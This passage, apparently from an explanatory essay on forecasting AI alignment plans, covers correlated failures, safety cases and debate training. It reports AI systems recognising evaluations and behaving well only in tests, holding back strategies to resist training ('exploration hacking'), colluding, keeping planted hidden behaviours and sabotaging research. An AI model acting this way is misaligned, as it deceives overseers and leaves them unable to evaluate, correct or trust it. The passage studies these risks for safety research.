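Most of the comparisons Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favour reference classes over conventional estimates. But Iceland's road agency had little to gain because its estimates were already good, and a long study of one Danish public project found no improvement. More importantly for AI, an earlier review they cite found no statistically validated tests outside engineering, so using the method on alignment research is an extrapolation.

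The best evidence on reference class forecasting in real use comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park found that 39 transport projects approved after that cost 5% more than budgeted on average, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 public projects. The British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects kept to them. In the United States, which had no such rule, budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects kept to them.

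The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier study covered public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 projects in Park's study were roads. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives an average overrun of 20.4% for roads, and adding 15% to every road budget would by itself cut that to about 5%. We would expect Park's result if the projects cost as much as before and only the budgets changed. This is still a success, because the people approving the projects had better information. But an alignment project can't extend a deadline set by competitors the way a road project can increase its budget by 15%. The method can show that an alignment plan is likely to be late, and someone then has to drop parts, add people or persuade developers to wait.

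A correction can also be too harsh. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worth building. A reviewer who rejects every alignment plan with a poor forecast could make the same mistake, particularly if the alternative is no plan.

People can manipulate the method too. If promoters know that a reviewer will raise their estimate, they can start with a lower one. A team proposing a safety plan could likewise claim a 90% chance that a part will work because it expects the reviewer to lower the figure. Another objection is that past frequencies measure known risks, whereas a new project may fail in a way that no earlier one did. This objection is especially strong for AI systems that could conceal their faults, because past road projects include no failures of that kind.

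The fiercest dispute is about why costs overrun. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news", objecting that his sample was unrepresentative and that he measured overruns from the budget at the decision to build rather than from the later, usually more accurate contract budget. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the earlier budget is the right one for judging whether decision-makers were well informed. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, but argued that it made projects look better than they are, since badly run projects are less likely to release data. They had found overruns in 86% of transport projects, and Love himself, in one of his studies, had found them in 95% of 58 Australian projects.

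Flyvbjerg's group says the root cause of overruns is bias, either honest optimism or deliberate underestimates meant to win approval. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for optimism comes from flawed methods. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Love's side gives more weight to complexity and uncertainty as causes. Cantarelli's group considers the question far from settled, and some studies they reviewed found that estimators were too pessimistic.

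Flyvbjerg's side seems to have the better of the argument about how often projects overrun, but the evidence on the causes is weaker. A road planner can use the distribution of past overruns without knowing what caused them, because the next road will probably resemble the last. Someone applying it to AI has to consider the causes. If overruns come from optimism and competition for funding, alignment researchers are likely to have the same problem, but if they come from bad ground and changes of route, there is much less reason to expect the figures to apply.

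### Whether AI makes the old records misleading

AI systems now do part of the research, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, but past projects had no such help. If research becomes several times faster, forecasts based on those projects could greatly overestimate how long the work will take.

The drug industry offers a partial test, since it uses AI in its programmes and records how often they fail. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above similar programmes without AI, but did no better in Phase II. The number of programmes was small, and too few had reached the end of Phase III to analyse. Success rates across the industry hadn't changed, and total development time matched its longest of the past decade because trials took longer and companies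 waited longer between them.

The 75% is less remarkable than it sounds because, according to Chancellor, drugs across the whole industry passed Phase I more than 75% of the time in 2006–08, before companies began using that phase to weed out drugs that didn't seem to work. If the gain is nevertheless real and the later stages keep Chancellor's rates, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Even if every drug passed Phase I, the chance would reach about 14%, because AI would have improved only that stage.

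Alignment research should gain more than this, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for patients to enrol or recover. But some stages are hard to speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over months of real use, or having people check work that they struggle to judge. If a part would take four years and AI makes three of those years' work ten times faster, the part still takes 1.3 years, including the full year of work that AI didn't speed up.

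Old records of how many years things take are therefore a poor guide. The tendency to underestimate may persist even after those records stop being useful. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved over 70 years, despite better data and models. But if AI progress keeps surprising people, forecasters may expect both the plan's parts and the dangerous systems to arrive later than they do.

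That second date matters as much as the first, because AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up the development of capable systems. The four-part plan has a 24% chance with a deadline in year 4. If AI doubles the pace of everything, the deadline moves to year 2, the teams fit four years of work into two, and the chance is still 24%. If the deadline moves to year 2 but safety work goes three times as fast, the teams complete six years' worth and the chance rises to 66%. If safety work goes only one and a half times as fast, they complete three years' worth and the chance falls to 6%.

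## Hidden coupling: shared assumptions and parts that interfere

A plan's authors can usually list its parts, but they rarely list the ways those parts depend on one another. Hidden coupling is a dependence that the plan doesn't state. It can make a plan either more or less likely to work than the product of its parts' probabilities, depending on the kind. Microscope AI, the plan to learn from a model without letting it act, could have all three of these:

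- A shared assumption: several parts rely on the same condition and fail together if it is false. Microscope AI uses transparency tools both to check the model and to extract its knowledge, and both uses assume that the tools show what the network really computes.
- Interference: one part makes another fail by working. Developers might simplify the network so that the tools can read it, and the simpler network might predict less well.
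- Errors passed downstream: one part hands a wrong result to another, which then does its own job correctly on bad input. If the tools extract a false claim about a drug, careful chemists could still make the wrong drug.

### Ariane 5

All three contributed to the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

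The rocket tracked its movements with two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other. Both units ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well.

One function in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 4 had used the feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 didn't need it. The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

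The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path.

The software was designed to shut down a unit's processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first and the active one followed within one 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

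The standby unit gave no protection because it shared the active unit's assumption about horizontal velocity. The shutdown rule worked as specified and turned off two units whose hardware was healthy. The main computer then followed its program and steered using false data. The Board traced the rule to a habit of planning for random hardware faults. An identical spare is a good defence against those faults, but it is useless against a design mistake because it contains the same mistake.

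Each unit had passed demanding tests on its own. But the specification for the units left out Ariane 5's flight path, so nobody tested them with it, and in the full flight simulations engineers replaced the real units with software models. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for that replacement, but still saw a "definite risk" in treating a unit as proven because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 data would have exposed the error. People treated the units as if they were at readiness level 9 on Ariane 5, when they had reached that level on Ariane 4.

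### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Ariane's two units were copies, so they unsurprisingly failed together. A more careful designer could have asked a second team to write the backup from scratch. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

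Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases before all of them ran on the same million cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

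Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of them.

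Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. That alone is enough to make programs' failures correlated, even if no programmer influences another. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each program fails on a random half of those and none of the rest. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of cases, but here they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

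The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method attacked the result anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, but with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the agents' 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

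Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 cases, while the average group of three failed 131. But more than half of that 387 comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 cases and could be outvoted by any two good ones. Voting removed the unusual errors, and no group of three failed more than 419 cases. It left the shared errors, so groups in which two members made the common mistake could not do much better than that.

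In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if their programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when the same model wrote the whole group. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a backup would matter most.

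A company that uses one model to write code, guard it and test it relies on the weakest of these combinations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that such a model would miss the same flaws at each stage, and cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. The evidence on that trend is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, though the models they tested were well behind the best of 2026.

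Alignment techniques differ from one another more than 27 programs written to one specification, so these ratios don't carry over directly. But the techniques often work on the same model, with similar training data, and researchers choose them using the same tests. Independence failed for programs written by students at two universities, so it would be generous to assume it for alignment techniques. Testing can't establish independence where reliability has to be extremely high, as Butler and Finelli argue for software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If ten layers are supposed to fail together only once in ten billion trials, nobody can run enough trials to check.

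### The same common cause in two plans

A small model shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose a plan has five parts, each with a 0.8 chance of working, and a 10% chance that an assumption behind all of them is false. If it is false, all five fail. If it is true, they succeed or fail independently. For each part to work 80% of the time overall, it must work with probability 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.889, when the assumption is true. Then

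P(all five work) = 0.9 × 0.889^5 ≈ 0.50

P(all five fail) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111^5 ≈ 0.10

Without the shared assumption, these would be 0.33 and 0.0003.

| Number of parts | All work, if independent | All work, with the shared assumption | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
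| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

The shared assumption makes parts fail in the same cases. A conjunctive plan fails as soon as one part does, so further failures in the same case do no extra harm, and more cases are left with no failures at all. A redundant plan fails only if every layer does, and a false assumption makes all the layers fail together. In this model, the assumption causes only half of each part's failures, yet the redundant plan is about 300 times more likely to fail than it would be with independent layers. Adding layers beyond the second hardly helps.

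Finding a shared assumption raises the conjunctive plan's estimated chance of success from 0.33 to 0.50 only if the original 0.8 for each part already allowed for the assumption being false. If each part's author took the assumption for granted, then 0.8 is the part's chance when the assumption is true, and the plan's chance falls to 0.9 × 0.8^5, or 0.29. An assessor has to ask the authors which they meant. This distinction barely matters for the redundant plan, because the chance that every layer fails is about 10% either way.

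Researchers can also use the model to decide what to test. Proving the shared assumption true would raise the conjunctive plan's chance of success only from 50% to 55%, but it would cut the redundant plan's chance of failure from 10% to about 0.002%. If researchers found the assumption false, both teams could stop relying on plans that would fail.

Errors passed downstream also tend to make parts fail together. In a conjunctive plan, this does little extra damage if the first part's failure would have made the plan fail anyway. An error is more dangerous when it is small enough for the first part to pass its own tests but large enough to make the next part fail. In a redundant plan, a backup that gets its information from the part it backs up may fail when that part does.

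### When one part works and another stops

Interference has the opposite effect from a shared assumption, because it makes one part more likely to fail when the other works. In the chain rule's terms, P(B|A) is lower than P(B), so the chance that both parts work is lower than the product of their separate chances. A redundant plan can often tolerate this, since if two layers conflict and one survives, the plan loses a layer but is still protected. A conjunctive plan can't, because it needs both parts to work.

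The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of parts. Five parts make ten pairs, and ten parts make 45. Suppose each part has a 0.8 chance of working alone, any two have a 5% chance of conflicting, and everything else is independent. The chance that all five parts work is then 0.8^5 × 0.95^10, or about 0.20, compared with 0.33 if none can conflict. With ten parts, possible conflicts reduce the chance from about 0.11 to 0.01.

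Machine learning seems especially prone to interference because its systems aren't modular. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, called this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A model learns to use all its inputs in combination, so changing one may change the best way to use the others. Changing the training data or training settings can have the same effect.

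Improving one part can therefore make the system worse. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, but never the same ones, so together they catch them all. Developers then retrain the first monitor, and it now misses only 5%, but the second monitor misses all of those too. The pair now lets through 5% of harmful outputs, up from none.

Sculley and colleagues also describe systems that use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. If the model's risk scores have always been too high, another team may have set its alarm threshold high to match. When the developers correct the scores, the alarm stops going off when it should. The paper is about Google's systems of a decade ago and doesn't report how often such problems occurred, but more recent experiments on language models do.

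*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of defences on six small open models, applying one defence after the other. Each defence was meant to prevent harmful answers, leaks of private data or stereotyped answers, and the two in a pair always had different aims. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence achieved its aim but weakened the first.

The most consistent conflicts came from training models to resist harmful requests after training them to avoid stereotypes. With one method of safety training, this undid 19% to 72% of the fairness gain in each of the 12 combinations. The largest single loss came in the opposite order, when training one model to avoid stereotypes undid 80% of an earlier safety gain. On the smallest model, applying a privacy defence after a safety defence undid 31% of the safety gain, but applying the safety defence second slightly improved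 privacy. Some pairs of defences strengthened each other.

A developer who needs safety, privacy and fairness needs several defences to work together, and these results show how that plan can fail even though every defence passes its own test. The count of 57 is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers trained each combination only once and counted conflicts of any size. The models were also very small by current standards. Still, *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 32 defended models, found that a defence against one risk significantly changed another in 77% of 166 comparisons, usually for the worse. Testing with simple questions sometimes missed damage that determined attempts to extract private data revealed.

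Researchers don't yet know exactly why this happens. In *SoK*, a survey of such side effects, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest that many occur because defences change how closely a model fits and memorises its training data, and attackers exploit these same properties. For example, adversarial training teaches a model to withstand manipulated inputs but can make it leak more private information (*Amulet*, 2025).

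Interference isn't inevitable. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefits of one kind of alignment training survived later reinforcement learning. In *Defenses at Odds*, changing the second round of training reduced the damage in six selected conflicts without cancelling the second defence's benefit. But the researchers could reduce the damage only because they had retested the first defence after applying the second.

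### Which alignment techniques share failures?

Defence in depth, the use of several protective layers, is standard in nuclear power, where operators rely on dependable normal operation, surveillance and emergency plans. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both cite defence in depth when describing their approach to safety. Whether it works for alignment depends on whether the techniques fail in the same situations.

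The comparison that Dung and Mai published in October 2025 was a first attempt to find out. Four of its seven techniques need a short explanation:

- human feedback rewards a model for outputs that people prefer;
- AI feedback uses another model's judgements, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong training has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model, in the hope that the model learns more than the supervisor knows;
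- representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that go with traits such as honesty, and changes them.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the safety tax | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
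| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models become deceptive early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
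| Alignment training generalises dangerously | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical columns, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. A developer who combined all three would have three layers, but five of the seven conditions could each defeat all three. These are also the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that supports the worry, in which researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in a model and three standard kinds of safety training, including human feedback, failed to remove it even in combination.

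Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could clearly defeat both, so Dung and Mai recommend research on using them together. They mention that nobody knows whether the two are compatible, which is a serious gap given the results on conflicting defences.

In most rows of the table, one technique can make up for another's weakness, as in a stack of layers. Cost is different because a developer has to pay for both techniques, and a cheap one doesn't make an expensive one affordable. Representation engineering and Scientist AI look even better by the table alone, since at least one of them has a "no" for every condition. But if nobody will pay for Scientist AI, nothing covers representation engineering's two weaknesses.

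The entries are two researchers' judgements, and they consider a few of them debatable. They write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. They also write that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest failure modes, but in the table representation engineering has two, the same number as iterated amplification.

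The table would have two larger limits even if every entry were right. A "yes" means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure, so the table doesn't show how likely a condition is or how often it would defeat a technique. Also, two techniques with "yes" in the same row might fail in different cases. Early deception could take many forms, for example, and one technique might catch some that another misses. The table is therefore better for choosing which pairs to test than for estimating the chance that all the layers fail. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which many developers would count among their main layers.

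### Tests that lose value together

Nearly all safety evaluations assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in real use, so they could fail together if it doesn't. This assumption becomes harder to defend as models get better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a recent case. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that the model showed more awareness of being evaluated than its predecessor. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw little misbehaviour in its tests, but concluded that such low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A few days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

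The model may still be aligned, and its safety training may have worked, but the developers have lost evidence in many places at once. Researchers use test results to choose between training methods, managers use them to decide on a release, and safety case writers use them to support several claims. These safeguards all depend on the same test results, even though they look separate on paper.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each of five independent tests would catch a misaligned model half the time. A misaligned model passes all five with probability 1/32, so after five clean results the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that a misaligned model would recognise all the tests and behave well in them. The same five clean results then reduce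 the chance of misalignment only to about 11%, and it would stay at about 11% even if the model passed a hundred more tests of the same kind.

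## A safety case built on debate, and how its doubts add up

A developer who wants to use a new system has to turn test results, proofs and assumptions into a single judgement about its safety. A safety case sets out the argument, but readers who have some doubt about every step still have to decide how far to trust the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried out a method for deciding this on part of an AI safety case.

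### From evidence to conclusion

The method, Assurance 2.0, comes from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It arranges a safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim might be that releasing a system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports the narrowest ones. Each step also needs a side-claim about why the support is good enough. If a drill shows that staff can take the system offline within a day, the side-claim is that the drill was realistic.

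A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the tree. It may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. For the drill, one defeater would be a sign that staff ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure.

Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first builds an argument in which each conclusion follows from the claims below it. Critics then look for defeaters, and the developer has to refute each one or change the system or the argument. Until then, the affected claim and everything above it count as unsupported. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outside critics, who don't share the developer's wish to find the system safe, and mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

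The argument must be coherent before anyone assigns probabilities. Barrett and colleagues studied a hypothetical fragment whose claim is that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The company has one day to detect the attack, five to update its safety case and one to shut the system down. Each of these three steps has a piece of evidence and a side-claim, and a further side-claim is that no time passes between the steps. The argument needs all seven of these parts.

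Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine confidence in the parts. The product method multiplies the confidences as if the parts were independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts all the doubts from 1, which gives the lower limit described earlier. This limit holds even if the parts are not independent, though Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes independence. For their example, they chose confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three pieces of evidence, with some further doubt about the side-claims. The product method then gave 20% for the whole fragment, and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

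How confident would the developer have to be in each part to reach 95% overall? If *p* is the confidence in each of the seven parts, then

Product: p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Both come to about 99.3%, because dependence between the parts hardly matters when every part is so reliable. Barrett and colleagues think this level would be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims in the fragment, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

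### How seriously to take the number

The 99.3% figure applies to an argument that needs all of its parts. Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim supported by several different lines of evidence could do better. The parts of their fragment also probably depend on one another, since the same team and budget might cover both detection and shutdown.

Both methods also tend to give a more thorough safety case a lower score, as happens with any long list of stages. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

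Many safety specialists distrust numerical methods for assessing confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway, whose study Barrett and colleagues summarise, found that the inventors of such methods usually illustrated them with examples but didn't test whether they worked. Some of the methods could give implausible results. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen were negative about numerical methods and only one was positive. Bloomfield and Rushby believe their method escapes most of this criticism because it checks the logic first and calculates cautiously. But they advise using the results to compare arguments, not as real probabilities of being right.

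That more modest use still has value. In the fragment, raising confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 90% would multiply the product by 1.5, while raising confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90% would multiply it by only 1.125. The developer should therefore work on detection first, whether or not the product is really 20%.

A low figure also doesn't mean that disaster is likely. A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, just as a weather forecaster using an unreliable method may still be right that tomorrow will be sunny. But the developer wouldn't have a good reason to think the system is safe.

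### Training by debate

The fragment is about an AI system that supposedly can't do much harm. Buhl and colleagues, who all worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considered the harder case of a system that could sabotage research if it tried. They set out what a developer would have to show to argue that the system won't.

The proposal relies on debate. One AI system answers a question, a second looks for flaws in it, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

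The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a computer program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The two narrow their disagreement to a single step in the function, which uses a shared code library, and then to which version of the library the company has installed. A person can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the program.

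A complete debate would explore every argument and every reply, which would take far too long, so an actual debate follows one path through them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though the players never try the alternatives. They assume that a complete debate would mostly reach the truth, and want to show that training can feasibly lead to nearly the same answers.

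The trained agent would do AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. In 12 hours it might do work that would take people one or two weeks. While it works, debates continue to assess its actions and the developers keep retraining it. The agent then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it survives a series of further debates.

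The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate doesn't drift past a slightly higher limit during use, because retraining continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate, because sabotaging a paper would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run.

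If any one claim is false, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues call for at least 15 pieces of evidence, and that covers only one type of harm in detail. Barrett calculates that 95% confidence in the whole argument would require about 99.7% confidence in each piece. Buhl and colleagues left two of the 15 blank because they didn't yet know what evidence could be used, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Most of what is missing concerns three assumptions: that the debaters really try their best strategies, that they can't win with arguments too complicated to refute, and that the judges are good enough.

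### Do the debaters try their best strategies?

Training can only reinforce what a model tries. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, and training would then never reward that argument. This is called exploration hacking. Training would look finished because neither debater was improving, even though a better strategy remained unused.

Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to stop training the debater that defends the answers and continue training its opponent. If the opponent's results soon improve a lot, the first debater may have been holding back. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward could be found. Neither amounts to a guarantee yet. They even call the belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium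 "mostly a hunch".

Later work has done more to confirm the problem than to solve it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models deliberately fine-tuned to hold back can resist later training, though monitors detected the simple forms the researchers studied. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a call for research from UK AISI, where Buhl and colleagues worked, lists the problem as a priority.

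Training could also miss the equilibrium even if the model does nothing to prevent it, because training gets stuck or needs too much time. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and is an author of the sketch, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that models could keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy collapsed. People can manage dozens of turns. Experiments with current models therefore provide little evidence about whether training would find the best strategies in long debates. On the readiness scale, exploration guarantees are at level 2, or perhaps 3 for spotting the simplest cases.

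### Arguments too complicated to refute

Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of her statements is false, but neither debater has enough computing power to find it. Bob, her opponent, has to choose a range to challenge and will probably choose one that contains no factor. If he does, Alice divides that range again, and in the end the judge checks a true statement and declares her the winner.

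This is an obfuscated argument. The problem first appeared in experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics questions. Some debaters won with long, plausible arguments containing a mistake that nobody in the debate, including the person making the argument, could find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing Bob's job. In their prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
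2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gets it only if she named the right direction. In the prime number example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. After another round, he is wrong by about one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

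Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, once training is close enough to equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that also determines how strict the theorem's two conditions are. The conditions are that Alice knows the right answers to the subclaims and that small errors about the subclaims can't easily overturn the main claim (stability).

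The first version of the proof was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction. Anyone who gave the theorem a 99.3% probability after reading the first version would have been too confident.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a topic support some method, and says that two thirds of them do. If most of them don't, she has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the papers she says support it, so his chance of catching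 a lie is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four.

With five such levels, his chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1 in 1,024 (4^5). The debaters therefore have to repeat the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching the lie. That is a lot of work, but if each claim has 99 subclaims, checking all of them down to the fifth level would take about 9.5 billion checks.

This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol honesty wins on average over many questions and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. But the new protocol covers exactly the same stable problems. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only be asked questions.

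A few months before Li and colleagues published, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Their result probably doesn't change the situation much, because the proofs cover only stable arguments and assume that training reaches the equilibrium. As a theorem about idealised debaters, it is at about level 3.

### What happens when an argument isn't stable

Stability has a precise measure, written ρ (rho). If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most *x*, the main claim's chance of being overturned is at most ρ × *x*. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. If Alice claimed a bare majority, with 50 papers out of 99, a mistake about any one of the 50 would overturn her conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

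Arguments in which every step has to hold are the worst case for debate. With ten required subclaims, ρ is 10, so debate saves nothing compared with checking all ten. Many mathematical proofs have this structure, and so does any claim that a plan with several necessary parts will work.

If stability fails, debate becomes less useful but not less safe. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, this is because Bob can assign low probabilities to many of the subclaims in an unstable argument. Alice then loses whether or not she was right, so instability doesn't help her win dishonestly.

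A developer has to be careful when counting errors. Five wrong answers to 1,000 questions is an error rate of 0.5%. But if instability left 800 of the questions unanswered, those five are 2.5% of the 200 answers that anyone will use.

Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is natural wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, and say we should distrust any argument that depends on getting fuzzy judgements exactly right. That seems fair for a question like "does this training method usually work?", but it is less reassuring for "does this code contain a flaw?", where one line can settle the answer. Evidence for stability is one of the two things missing from the safety case.

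### Can people judge the debates?

Random mistakes by judges mostly average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and experiments since then support that expectation.

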